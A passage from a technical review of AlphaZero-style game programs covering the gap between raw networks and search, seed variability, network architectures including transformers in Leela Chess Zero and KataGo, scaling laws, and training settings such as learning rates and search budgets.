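The AlphaGo Zero paper compares the raw network with the search player on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the search player reached 5,185 points. The raw network, which played its most probable move without searching, reached 3,055, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that had beaten Fan Hui with the help of search. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the search player. No tournament is long enough to check this rate, so the gap is best read as showing only that the difference is very large.

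*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the same gap for KataGo, an open-source Go program trained through similar self-play. Without search, KataGo's network is about as strong as a weak professional, with a rating of 2,738 on a scale for human players. Eight simulations per move add about 325 points, and 512 add about 1,762, enough to put the program more than 600 points above the best human. Each doubling from 8 to 512 simulations adds about 240 points on average. Tian and colleagues found a gain of about 200 points per doubling for ELF OpenGo's final model. The KataGo estimates assume that rating differences add up, so if one player leads a second by 300 points and the second leads a third by 300, the first leads the third by 600.

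In chess, Ruoss and colleagues tested two ways of playing without tree search. The first plays the move the network rates most probable. The second runs the network on the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value. This looks one move ahead and needs about 30 network evaluations instead of one. AlphaZero scored 1,777 points with the first method, 1,992 with the second and 2,470 with a tree search of 400 simulations. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero, scored 2,292, 2,418 and 2,858, in the same order.

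| Program | Game | Most probable move | Search player | Search per move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds | 2,130 |
| KataGo | Go | 2,738 | 4,500 | 512 simulations | 1,762 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations | 566 |

The smaller differences in chess do not show that search matters less there, because the search budgets differ and frequent draws compress chess ratings. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) estimate that removing AlphaZero's search lowers its chess rating by about 1,000 points.

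Comparing programs by name alone can be misleading. Leela beats AlphaZero by 388 points when both search, but Leela's value network without tree search is 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Ratings also depend on the opponents. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) mentions a bot that plays using only Leela's move probabilities and has achieved ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. On the same site, Ruoss and colleagues measured 2,224 for a Leela network playing this way against other bots. The two Leela networks were not identical, but one of the Ruoss team's own networks scored 2,299 against bots and 2,895 against humans, so the opponents alone can change a rating by hundreds of points.

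Training pushes the raw network towards the search probabilities, but the network still plays far worse than the search, partly because it has to produce in a single pass what the search works out over hundreds of evaluations. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) adds that search can make up for a mediocre policy, so training only has to make the policy good enough to guide the search. In its experiments, AlphaZero played optimally with search and much worse without it. An agent trained with a modified method called VISA-VIS also played optimally with search, but its raw network was significantly stronger than AlphaZero's, an improvement that a comparison of the search players alone would have missed.

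The same work describes positions in which the two outputs of AlphaZero's network contradict each other. In one, the move probabilities favour a winning move while the value output predicts a loss. Two players that use the same weights without tree search can therefore choose different moves if one uses the move probabilities and the other uses the value output.

### Search as an operator on training procedures

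Li and Wellman treat search at playing time as an operator, something that takes one training procedure and returns another. Let S_k stand for adding a search with k simulations per move. If M is the original procedure, the new procedure M′ is

M′(G, Θ′, ω) = S_k(M(G, Θ, ω))

where Θ′ contains the old hyperparameters Θ and the new one, k. Training runs exactly as before. Afterwards, the program searches with the trained networks instead of playing directly from their move probabilities. The search needs a value network as well as a policy, so M has to supply both.

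AlphaZero uses the same search in training and in play, which makes it easy to overlook that these are separate choices. Li and Wellman test other combinations, using a version of Gumbel AlphaZero's search that they adapted to games with hidden information:

| | Plays without search | Plays with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without search** | IDPPO | IDPPO with search added |
| **Trained with search** | Policy network only | Full search method |

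The top right cell is for a policy that learned without search and uses search only when it plays. The bottom left cell corresponds to AlphaZero's raw network. In Li and Wellman's negotiation games, each version with search did better than its own policy network.

Under this definition, AlphaZero's raw network, its search player with 400 simulations and its search player with 800 are the outputs of three different procedures, even if all three use the same weights from the same run. A fair comparison with another learner has to state k, because the search player uses more computing time on every move. Unlike the raw network, the search player also needs a simulator of the game during play.

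### What changes with the seed

In the 2018 *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero's training achieved similar performance in all independent runs and conclude that its high performance is repeatable. This is good evidence that AlphaZero's strength did not depend on a lucky seed. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, the MuZero paper, shows that related methods can be less consistent. Across ten runs per video game, the standard deviation of the score was 7% of the mean in *Ms. Pac-Man* but 81% in *Q\*bert*.

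Training runs can produce players of similar strength that play differently. Even two perfect players may choose different moves, because a position often has several moves of equal value. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* gives an example from the Ruy Lopez, a popular chess opening. The table shows the raw network's probabilities for Black's third move in four training runs with different seeds, each after a million steps.

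| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin Defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

In two runs the network strongly prefers the Berlin Defence, and in two it strongly prefers the pawn move. According to the paper, there is no major difference between the two replies in chess theory, so small random differences early in training may be enough to determine which one the network prefers. Once it prefers a move, self-play produces more games with that move and fewer with the alternative.

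AlphaZero's reported preference for the Berlin Defence, an element of its style, belongs to particular runs and not to the training procedure. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) states that AlphaZero has a "strong preference" for this opening, and AlphaZero chose it in both of the 2017 preprint's example games that it played as Black. But in two of the four runs above, the network preferred another move. Findings about when the network learns human chess concepts and in which layers they appear were more stable, with similar results in a second run.

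Runs may also have different weaknesses. Zahavy and colleagues trained three ordinary AlphaZero players with different seeds and gave them chess puzzles that are hard for computers. Together they solved more puzzles than one of them alone. Part of this gain is automatic if a puzzle counts as solved whenever any of the three finds the answer. But the group also did better when a fixed rule used the search statistics to choose one player's answer, without knowing the solution. This suggests that the players did not all fail on the same puzzles.

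Some weaknesses seem to come from the training games, and training with another seed may not remove them. One set of puzzles contained positions that chess players had composed to confuse computers. An ordinary run would be unlikely to reach such positions, whatever its seed. After a shortened training run, AlphaZero solved 3.64% of them using a million simulations per position. When Zahavy and colleagues let some self-play games start from these positions, without showing AlphaZero the solutions, the figure rose to 96.23%.

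### Training a diverse team

Zahavy and colleagues also made diversity a goal of training. Their system, AZ_db, trains up to ten players in one network. An additional input identifies the player, much as the colour grid identifies the side. One run therefore produces up to ten policy profiles with a single set of weights.

Player 0 tries only to win. The others also receive a reward for using the board differently from their teammates. For each player i, the system records ψᵢ, which describes how often each kind of piece stands on each square on average. It then finds the teammate j whose average is closest. If d is the distance between ψᵢ and ψⱼ, the diversity reward for a position with features φ is

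r = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

The last part is large when the position is more typical of player i than of player j. It is multiplied by a factor that depends on a target distance ℓ. At half of ℓ, the factor is 0.875, so the player gains by becoming more distinctive. At ℓ it is 0, and only the result of the game counts. At 1.5 times ℓ it is about −2.4, which pulls the player back towards its teammate. Without this limit, players could become very different by playing badly.

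The resulting players castled at different times, set up their pawns differently and chose different openings. In 3,233 opening positions, the team found an average of 2.45 different moves per position with 400 search simulations, the number used in training, and 1.65 with 100,000. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that stronger play may allow less variety, or that the players learned to differ specifically at 400 simulations.

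To measure its strength, each member of the team played against an ordinary AlphaZero that had trained on the same total number of games. The matches started from 74 openings, deliberately unbalanced to reduce draws. Player 0 scored 54.25%, a lead of about 30 Elo points, even though it had shared its training games with nine others. Choosing a suitable player for each opening raised the score to 57.18%, a lead of about 50 points. This choice relied on results from other games with the same opening, so the higher score measures what the team can gain when such results are available in advance.

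A team's advantage on puzzles could come from getting several attempts at each one. To check this, Zahavy and colleagues let player 0 repeat its search with different random choices, giving it as many attempts as the team had players. The diverse team still solved more puzzles at every team size and search budget they tried.

Player 0 was the strongest overall, but it was not the best in any single opening or with either colour. Player 2 scored highest as White, with 69.86% compared with player 0's 68.27%, and player 9 scored highest as Black, though by a margin too small to mean much. A policy profile needs only one policy per side, so the strongest profile from such a run might combine one player's White policy with another's Black policy.

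## Network architecture and size

The network's architecture and size are among the hyperparameters Θ. They matter because training covers only a tiny fraction of the positions in chess or Go. For a position outside the training games, the network's output depends on the patterns that position shares with the training positions, and some architectures learn certain patterns much more easily than others. Two networks with different architectures can therefore train on the same games, give similar outputs for the positions in them, and still play differently in other positions.

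### Encoding a position

AlphaZero's network receives a position as a stack of grids, called planes, each the size of the board. The input has 17 planes for Go, as described earlier, and 119 for chess. For the current chess position and each of the seven before it, twelve planes show where each side's six kinds of pieces stand, and two more count repetitions. Another seven planes, each filled with a single number, give the mover's colour, the move count, the four castling rights and the number of moves without progress, which the rules limit. The total is 8 × 14 + 7 = 119. Shogi, in which captured pieces can return to the board, uses 362 planes.

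The network's move output is also structured around the board. In Go it has 362 entries, one for each point and one for passing. In chess it has 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 entries, each representing the square a piece moves from and one of 73 ways to move it. Of these ways, 56 are moves of one to seven squares in one of eight directions, 8 are knight's moves, and 9 are promotions to a piece other than a queen. Silver and colleagues report in the AlphaZero preprint that training was slightly slower with a plain list of moves, but the final result was almost the same.

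They also found that training worked with many reasonable encodings. In a small network, however, the choice of encoding can matter a great deal. Chen, Arjonilla and colleagues (2026), in *WallZero*, trained AlphaZero agents for WallGo, a game in which players move stones and build walls to enclose territory. Four agents with different inputs trained for the same time and then played each other. The agent that received only the stones, the walls and the player to move won 11% of its games. Adding three input planes for territory raised this to 27%, and adding two more, which showed the squares each player could reach in one turn, raised it to 79%. The stones and walls already determine the reachable squares, so the last two planes added no new information, but the network no longer had to compute those squares itself.

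### The convolutional residual network

A convolutional layer turns one stack of planes into another. To compute the value at a point on the board, it takes the 3 × 3 square around that point on every incoming plane, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. One set of weights is a *filter*, and each filter produces one new plane. The layer applies the same filter at every point, so a filter that responds to a certain shape of stones in one corner also responds to that shape in the centre. This lets the network use what it learned in one place all over the board.

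Sharing weights in this way also keeps the network small. AlphaGo Zero's layers had 256 filters each. A layer with 256 input planes and 256 output planes has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 ≈ 590,000 weights, whatever the size of the board. Connecting every input value to every output value on a 19 × 19 board would require about 8.5 billion weights.

AlphaGo Zero grouped these layers into *residual blocks*. Each block passes its input x through two convolutional layers, which compute a function F(x), and outputs x + F(x). The block only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. The network in the three-day run had one convolutional layer and 19 residual blocks, usually counted as 20 blocks, and the network in the 40-day run had 40 blocks.

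After the last block, the network splits into two *heads*. The policy head reduces the 256 planes to two and computes a score for each move from all the values in those two. The value head reduces the 256 planes to one, passes it through a layer of 256 units and outputs the value estimate v.

### Why Go suits convolution better than chess

In the AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues note that the rules of Go are the same everywhere on the board and that captures depend on neighbouring points. Both properties suit the design of a convolutional layer. Chess has neither property. A pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank and promotes only on the last rank, castling differs between kingside and queenside, and a queen can cross the board in one move.

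Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) illustrates how distance is a problem for convolutional networks. A 3 × 3 filter carries information one square further per layer, so information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven layers to reach a1, the opposite corner. A 20-block tower has 39 layers, which is enough, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish with this kind of network. But layers that relay information across the board have less capacity for using it.

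Go also has some long-range patterns, such as the *ladder*, a sequence of forced captures that can run across the whole board. Human players learn about ladders early, but according to the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues, the program understood them much later in training than other elements of the game. Convolution may partly explain the delay, but so may the number of moves in a ladder, and a single training run cannot separate the two explanations.

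### AlphaGo Zero's comparison of four designs

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, used plain convolutional layers and separate networks for policy and value. AlphaGo Zero changed both. To measure the effect of each change, Silver and colleagues trained all four combinations on the same 2 million self-play games and let each network play with AlphaGo Zero's search at five seconds per move.

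| | Policy and value in one network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| **Residual, 20 blocks** | AlphaGo Zero's design | Two residual towers |
| **Plain convolutional, 12 blocks** | One plain tower | AlphaGo Lee's design |

Residual networks improved playing strength by over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added around another 600. A 600-point Elo lead corresponds to an expected score of about 97%.

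The first gain comes from greater depth as well as the skip connections, because the residual towers were more than three times as deep. The second gain comes partly from speed, since a single network takes less time per position and leaves more time for search. Silver and colleagues think it matters more that the shared layers have to find features useful for both tasks. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting human professionals' moves but better at predicting who won, and it played much better.

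The training games were fixed, so the differences must come from what each network learned from them and how fast it ran. In a full training run, a stronger network would also generate different games to learn from, an effect this experiment leaves out.

### KataGo's additions

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) tested architectural changes in complete self-play runs. His program KataGo surpassed Tian and colleagues' ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. Wu estimated that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation ELF OpenGo used.

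One of the changes is *global pooling*. In two or three of the residual blocks, the network computes the average and maximum of some planes over the entire board. A small learned layer turns these numbers into adjustments, which the network adds at every point of the remaining planes, so each point receives a summary of the whole board in a single step. Wu expected this to help with *ko*, a fight over repeated captures in which moves far away on the board can decide the outcome. It might also help the network play safe when ahead, as strong human players do.

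KataGo's network also has extra outputs that predict the opponent's next move, the final score and which player will own each point of the board at the end. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which reports training opponents that defeat KataGo, explains that these outputs serve only to speed up training. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the result of the game doesn't show where the error was, but the ownership predictions will be wrong in that corner, so training can correct the right part of the evaluation.

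Wu measured the effect of each change by repeating the training without it. The table gives the ratings after the same amount of self-play computation, about two days' worth, and how much longer training took to reach the same rating without each change.

| Version | Rating | Training time compared with full KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Full KataGo | 1,329 | 1 |
| No prediction of the opponent's move | 1,255 | 1.30 |
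| No Go-specific inputs and optimisations | 1,168 | 1.55 |
| No global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| No ownership and score predictions | 1,139 | 1.65 |

Global pooling had little effect early on but a larger one later, so a shorter experiment would have understated its effect. Each row describes a single run, so the smaller differences are less certain than the larger ones.

KataGo's network also grew during training, in three steps, from 6 blocks of 96 planes to 20 blocks of 256, which needed about 24 times as much computation per position. Each larger network trained in the background on the same games and replaced the current one once its average loss had caught up. The early games, from which even a small network learns quickly, therefore took little computation to produce.

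### Transformers in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero began with convolutional networks like AlphaZero's. The project's *2022 Progress!* (2023) describes the first move away from them, a policy head based on *attention*. The project then replaced the whole network with a *transformer*, the attention-based architecture used in large language models.

In a chess transformer, each of the 64 squares has a list of d numbers, x_i, that describes it. An attention layer calculates how much square i should take from each square j:

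e_ij = (x_i W^Q) · (x_j W^K) / √d

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

z_i = Σ_j α_ij (x_j W^V)

The matrices W^Q, W^K and W^V contain learned weights. The e_ij are scores, the α_ij are those scores converted into shares that add up to 1, and z_i is the new description of square i. Each layer does this calculation several times in parallel with different weights, and each parallel calculation is called an *attention head*. A square can receive information from any other square in one layer, however far apart they are, as a1 can from h8.

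These formulas do not say where on the board a square lies, and the network needs this information in some other form. Many methods from language processing favour neighbouring words. That would be a poor fit for chess, where a bishop affects distant squares on its diagonal more than the square beside it. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, compared three solutions in a small network of 6 million parameters:

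- Adding learned numbers to each square's description let the network predict 57.44% of the moves in unseen self-play games.
- Adding a learned number to e_ij for each horizontal and vertical displacement raised this to 58.23%.
- Learning separate vectors for every pair of squares, which modify both the scores and the information passed on, raised it to 59.27%.

Doubling the size of the network adds about 1.5 percentage points, less than the difference between the first solution and the best one. In a larger network of 243 million parameters, most attention heads followed the moves of a particular piece. Some, for example, connected each square with those a knight's move away.

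The small transformer used about an eighth of the computation of AlphaZero's raw network and was rated 2,105 when playing its most probable move, against 1,620 for AlphaZero's network. Ruoss and colleagues' figure of 1,777 for AlphaZero, given earlier, comes from a different list, and only differences within a list are meaningful. Some of the 485-point lead may well come from better training data than AlphaZero's rather than from architecture, because Monroe and Chalmers trained on games that a Leela transformer of about 100 million parameters had played with search. Leela Chess Zero also found transformers stronger, reporting that its transformer BT4 is nearly 300 points stronger without search than its best convolutional network, with fewer parameters and less computation.

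BT4 also adapts its attention to the position. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a module compresses the whole board into a short description and uses it to adjust the score e_ij for every pair of squares. The same paper cites a finding that the middle layers of a smaller Leela transformer sometimes identify a strong move that the final output ranks lower. The raw policy may therefore omit some of the information the network has computed.

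Monroe and Chalmers give examples of what their large network recognises. In one position from a game between Leela and Stockfish, the side that is behind can build a *fortress*, a defensive setup that the opponent cannot break through. The network gives the only saving move a probability of 93% and rates a draw as by far the most likely result. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as won for the other side, but it ended in a draw. In another position, the network gives its highest probability, 37%, to a move that traps a rook. When one pawn is removed so that the trap no longer works, the probability drops to 5%. These examples compare a transformer with Stockfish, however, and do not show that a convolutional network would have missed the same ideas.

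The advantage carries over to play with search. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela, using a 191-million-parameter transformer, won several elite computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. KataGo has since moved to transformers as well. *Transformers are here*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes the service's analysis as significantly stronger with the same number of simulations and nearly the same speed, but gives no figures.

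Architecture alone does not determine performance. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) compares T2 and T80, two networks of the same design. Further reinforcement learning made T80 considerably better at the hardest puzzles.

### Power laws for size and computation

How much does a larger network gain within the same design? Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied this with Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex is convenient because its difficulty changes with the size of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, ranging from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and set the rating of perfect play to 0. Between random and perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of training computation C, on a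 board of width n, was about

rating = 510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · n − 4,400

Ten times the computation thus adds about 500 points. Each additional row lowers playing strength by 430 points, which takes 10^(430/510) ≈ 7 times as much computation to make up. Results on the smaller boards predicted those on the larger ones well. Jones also found that training and search can replace each other. On the 9 × 9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much computation needed about one-fifteenth as much search computation to play at the same strength.

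A player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the games, or 70% by the fitted slope. Jones notes that a simple game behaves in almost the same way. Each player draws random numbers, with the number of draws proportional to its computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two thirds of the time. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence.

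Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, separated the size of the network from the computation. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. The networks were simple ones without convolution, with hidden layers of 4 to 256 neurons, and each setting had six seeds. For two agents with N_i and N_j parameters, both trained until they stopped improving, the expected score of agent i was

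E = 1 / (1 + (N_j / N_i)^α)

A second law of the same form relates strength to training computation, provided each agent has the best network size for the amount of computation used to train it. A third law gives that best size as a power of the computation.

| Game | Exponent for size | Exponent for computation | Exponent for best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Pentago | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
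| Oware | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

If one Connect Four network has 10,000 parameters and another has 100,000, then with α = 0.88 the larger one has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.1^0.88) ≈ 88%, a lead of 400 × 0.88 = 352 Elo points. A network twice the size of its opponent would have an expected score of 65%, a lead of 106 points. The law applies when both players run the same number of simulations per move, although each simulation takes more computation with the larger network. When Neumann and Gros gave all networks the same computation per move instead, larger ones were still stronger up to a certain size, beyond which the reduction in search outweighed the benefit of a larger network.

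The exponent for the best network size follows from the other two. If strength grows like N^0.88 with network size N and like C^0.55 with computation C, the best N must grow like C^(0.55/0.88), or close to C^0.62. With ten times the computation, the network should therefore be about four times as large, and the rest of the computation should go into longer training. By this rule, the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero networks were up to 100 times too small for the computation used to train them. However, this conclusion extrapolates a long way from small games and simple networks to residual networks in chess and Go, and a smaller network has the advantage of searching faster in a match.

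The scaling laws also stop holding near perfect play. In Connect Four, ratings stopped rising once the agents came within about ten points of a perfect player. Greater strength in matches also did not make value estimates more accurate on all positions. On Connect Four positions reached by random moves, the error of these estimates hardly changed with network size, and the largest networks did slightly worse than medium ones.

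### When larger networks play worse

In Oware, an African board game in which players capture seeds from pits, agents' ratings rose with network size at first and then fell. A large network can represent any policy that a smaller one can, so the decline must come from training. Neumann and Gros first suspected the input, which consists of whole numbers instead of zeros and ones. Bringing back AlphaGo Zero's test of each new network against the current best fixed a similar failure in a toy game.

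In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found the same reversal in checkers and proposed a different explanation. They counted how often each position occurs in self-play. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of the n-th most common position is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between 0.8 and 1. This is *Zipf's law*, best known from word frequencies. With α = 1, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. Random play produces a similar pattern, so it arises mainly from how the game branches rather than from good strategy.

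The networks predict the results of common positions better than those of rare ones, even though the common positions are mostly openings, which are much harder to solve by calculation. How often a position appears in training seems to affect the networks' accuracy more than how difficult it is.

In Connect Four and Pentago, players fill an empty board, and late positions rarely repeat. In Oware and checkers, they remove pieces, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions. The larger Oware networks predicted these late positions better than smaller networks did but were worse in the opening. As training continued, the largest network's opening predictions improved and then got worse, while its endgame predictions kept improving. The endgame gains matter less than the opening losses, since search can solve most simple endings without the network, but opening play depends on the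 network's predictions. In Oware, increasing network size therefore changes which positions the policy plays well, not just how fast it learns.

Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgets openings because the values of opening positions keep changing as play improves, whereas the result of a late position is almost settled. They have not confirmed this mechanism. Removing all late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, perhaps because how late a position occurs is only a rough guide to what the large networks learn too well.

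## Learning rate, search budget and other training settings

Besides the network's design, Θ contains settings that control training, such as the learning rate, the amount of search for each self-play move and the amount of noise the program adds at the root. AlphaZero took most of its values for these settings from AlphaGo Zero, and later experiments have tested how much the result of training depends on them.

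### What the learning rate does

A training step calculates the gradient g of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

new θ = θ − ε · g

The *learning rate* ε sets the size of the step. The gradient g is only an estimate because it comes from a random batch of positions. Large steps bring quick progress at first, but they follow the randomness of each batch, which keeps the weights from settling. Researchers usually start with a high rate and lower it during training.

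The trade-off appears even when a program learns a single number. Suppose it estimates the value v of a position that White wins half the time and loses half the time. With a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, the correct value is 0. After each game, the program moves v a fraction a of the way towards the result.

| Fraction a | Games needed to halve an error | Typical fluctuation around 0 |
|---|---|---|
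| 0.2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 34 | 0.10 |
| 0.002 | 346 | 0.03 |

Reducing the fraction *a* to a tenth of its value makes learning about ten times slower and reduces the fluctuation to about a third. A program that starts with *a* = 0.2 and reduces it later learns quickly at first and more precisely afterwards.

In self-play, the learning rate affects future training examples because the network generates them, whereas in image recognition the examples stay the same whatever the learning rate is. If a large step makes the network overrate a bad move, the next games will contain more of that move, and training on those games has to correct the mistake. If the steps are very small, successive networks are almost identical and tend to produce similar games, so there is less to learn from them.

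Tian and colleagues encountered this kind of feedback in ELF OpenGo, their reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. Early in training, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon. These games counted as wins for White, which seemed to confirm the error, and they made the training data less varied. Tian and colleagues stopped the feedback by sampling equally from games that Black had won and games that White had won.

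### AlphaZero's published settings

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, about 2.9 billion positions in total, and used 800 simulations per move in self-play. According to the preprint, the learning rate started at 0.2 for every game and dropped to 0.02, 0.002 and 0.0002 during training. Silver and colleagues say in the preprint that they changed only the root noise between games. In the *Science* paper, they say they also changed the learning-rate schedule.

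The supplement to the *Science* paper gives the learning rate schedule in pseudocode. Matthew Lai, a co-author, posted the relevant part in a chess forum thread, *Alphazero news* (2018). The rate starts at 0.2 for chess and shogi and at 0.02 for Go.

| Setting | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, first 100,000 steps | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Up to step 300,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
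| Up to step 500,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Up to step 700,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Root noise α | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Maximum length of a game, in moves | 512 | 512 | 722 |

The pseudocode also sets the momentum to 0.9, so each step repeats 90% of the previous one. If the gradient stays the same, the weights eventually move ten times as far per step as they would with ε alone. The maximum length also differs between games, although neither paper lists it as an exception. One can treat it either as part of the game's rules, and so of G, or as a training setting in Θ.

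In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 steps, just when the second learning-rate cut was due. In shogi, it overtook the champion program Elmo after 110,000 steps, shortly after the first cut. The cuts may have caused a jump in strength, but confirming this would require a run without them. In Go, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 165,000 steps in the preprint and after 74,000 in the *Science* paper. The lower starting rate in the *Science* run may have helped, but that run also differed in other ways, including taking 13 days instead of 34 hours.

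AlphaZero reused settings that AlphaGo Zero's developers had already tuned, which also qualifies the claim that it works without game-specific tuning. The developers had used *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. The settings they chose for Go may not be the best ones for chess and shogi.

### Fluctuating strength in ELF OpenGo

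ELF OpenGo trained for 500,000 steps at each of three learning rates, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. These rates and the batch size of 2,048 positions were half of those AlphaZero used for Go. If the loss is averaged over the batch, as is usual, each position had the same influence on the weights in both programs.

Tian and colleagues measured progress by playing the new network against an earlier prototype, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The new network matched the prototype after about a million steps and won 60% of games by the end. The swings between checkpoints described earlier appeared even against weaker versions of the prototype, and they persisted at lower learning rates. Smaller steps should reduce the effect of each batch, as in the table of fractions above, so random batches alone would not explain this persistence. The changing supply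 of self-play games may also contribute.

Tian and colleagues continued training to 2 million steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, but the network hardly improved and training became unstable. They suspect the games lacked variety, either because the network had reached its limit or because nearly identical networks were producing the games. A larger store of past games might help at such low rates. They also estimate that 250,000 steps at each of the three original rates could have given similar strength in half the time.

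Cutting the learning rate can also affect some skills differently from overall strength. Tian and colleagues tested checkpoints on positions from 100 Go games with ladders. Ladder play generally improved while the rate stayed fixed, got worse after each cut and then recovered. The network still made mistakes late in training, even with 6,400 simulations per move.

Several other settings turned out to matter:

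- **Balance of exploration.** In shortened training runs, Tian and colleagues tried 0.5, 1.5 and 5 for the constant c in the selection rule, and 1.5 clearly worked best. DeepMind's first two papers on self-play without human games had not given its value.
- **New games per training step.** ELF OpenGo generated about 13 games per step, and training suffered when the ratio fell well below 10, probably because the network overfitted. AlphaZero generated about 30 per step in Go, with batches twice as large.
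- **Weight of the two losses.** By accident, one run multiplied the policy part of the loss by 1/362. The program reached roughly the level of a strong amateur and then hardly improved.

Tian and colleagues also compared AlphaGo Zero's training routine, which includes the 55% test, with AlphaZero's continuous updating. They trained a small network with each routine for 12 hours on the same hardware, and the network trained with AlphaZero's routine won 100–0. Much of this margin probably comes from speed. On their full system, continuous updating produced more than five times as many self-play moves in the same time because the machines no longer had to wait for each other. The result therefore favours AlphaZero's routine as a whole under a time limit, but it does not isolate the effect of the test.

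### Search budget during training

More simulations per move give better training targets but leave time for fewer games. AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo used 1,600 simulations per self-play move, twice as many as AlphaZero.

In *Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General*, Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2019) varied the search budget and 11 other settings in Othello on a 6 × 6 board. They tested a default, a lower and a higher value for each setting, changing one setting at a time, for a total of 25 training runs. Training took 26 hours with 25 simulations per move, 44 hours with the default of 100, and 65 hours with 200. The run with 200 simulations was the strongest after 60 rounds of self-play and training, but by round 100 it had fallen back and was no better than the default.

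Learning rates of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 produced a similar pattern. At 0.01 the rating rose quickly but dropped towards the end, and 0.001 gave the best final result. This matches the usual account of large and small step sizes. However, Wang and colleagues trained only one network per value, so a different seed might have changed the ranking.

The sweep also shows that a low training loss is a poor guide to strength. Training only on games from the latest round gave the lowest loss, but keeping the games from the last 40 rounds produced a high, stable rating sooner. Wang and colleagues attribute the low loss to overfitting.

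Changing one setting at a time has another weakness, because the effects of settings can interfere with each other, as *Learning to Play* points out. The best number of simulations may depend on the number of games, for example. The same team therefore tested combinations in *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (Wang, Emmerich and colleagues, 2020). They chose three values for each of four settings and trained a player for every combination:

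| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Rounds of self-play and training | 25, 50, 75 |
| Games per round | 10, 20, 30 |
| Simulations per move | 25, 50, 75 |
| Passes through the data per round | 5, 10, 15 |

This gave 81 players, which played each other and a random player in 3,321 pairings of ten games each. Higher values generally led to stronger play, but the number of rounds mattered most. Tripling the rounds also triples the total numbers of games, simulations and passes through the data, so part of the gain comes from more training. But when Wang and colleagues compared ratings with training time, long runs with few passes per round still did well. In each round the network learns from games by a slightly better player, whereas extra passes through the same games can lead to overfitting. With 75 simulations, 10 passes gave better results than 15.

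The best weighting of the two losses also depends on the game. Wang and colleagues trained eight networks for each of several versions of the loss. Training only on the value loss produced the strongest players in 6 × 6 Othello and on both Connect Four boards, but training only on the policy loss was best in Gobang, in which players try to make four in a row on a small board. ELF OpenGo's accident suggests that value training alone would work poorly in full-size Go, where a search without good move probabilities has far more moves to examine. Results from small games may therefore not apply to large ones.

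### Choosing the root noise

The noise setting α controls how evenly the random numbers η(a) are spread over the legal moves. A small α gives almost all the noise to a few moves, while a large α gives every move nearly the same amount.

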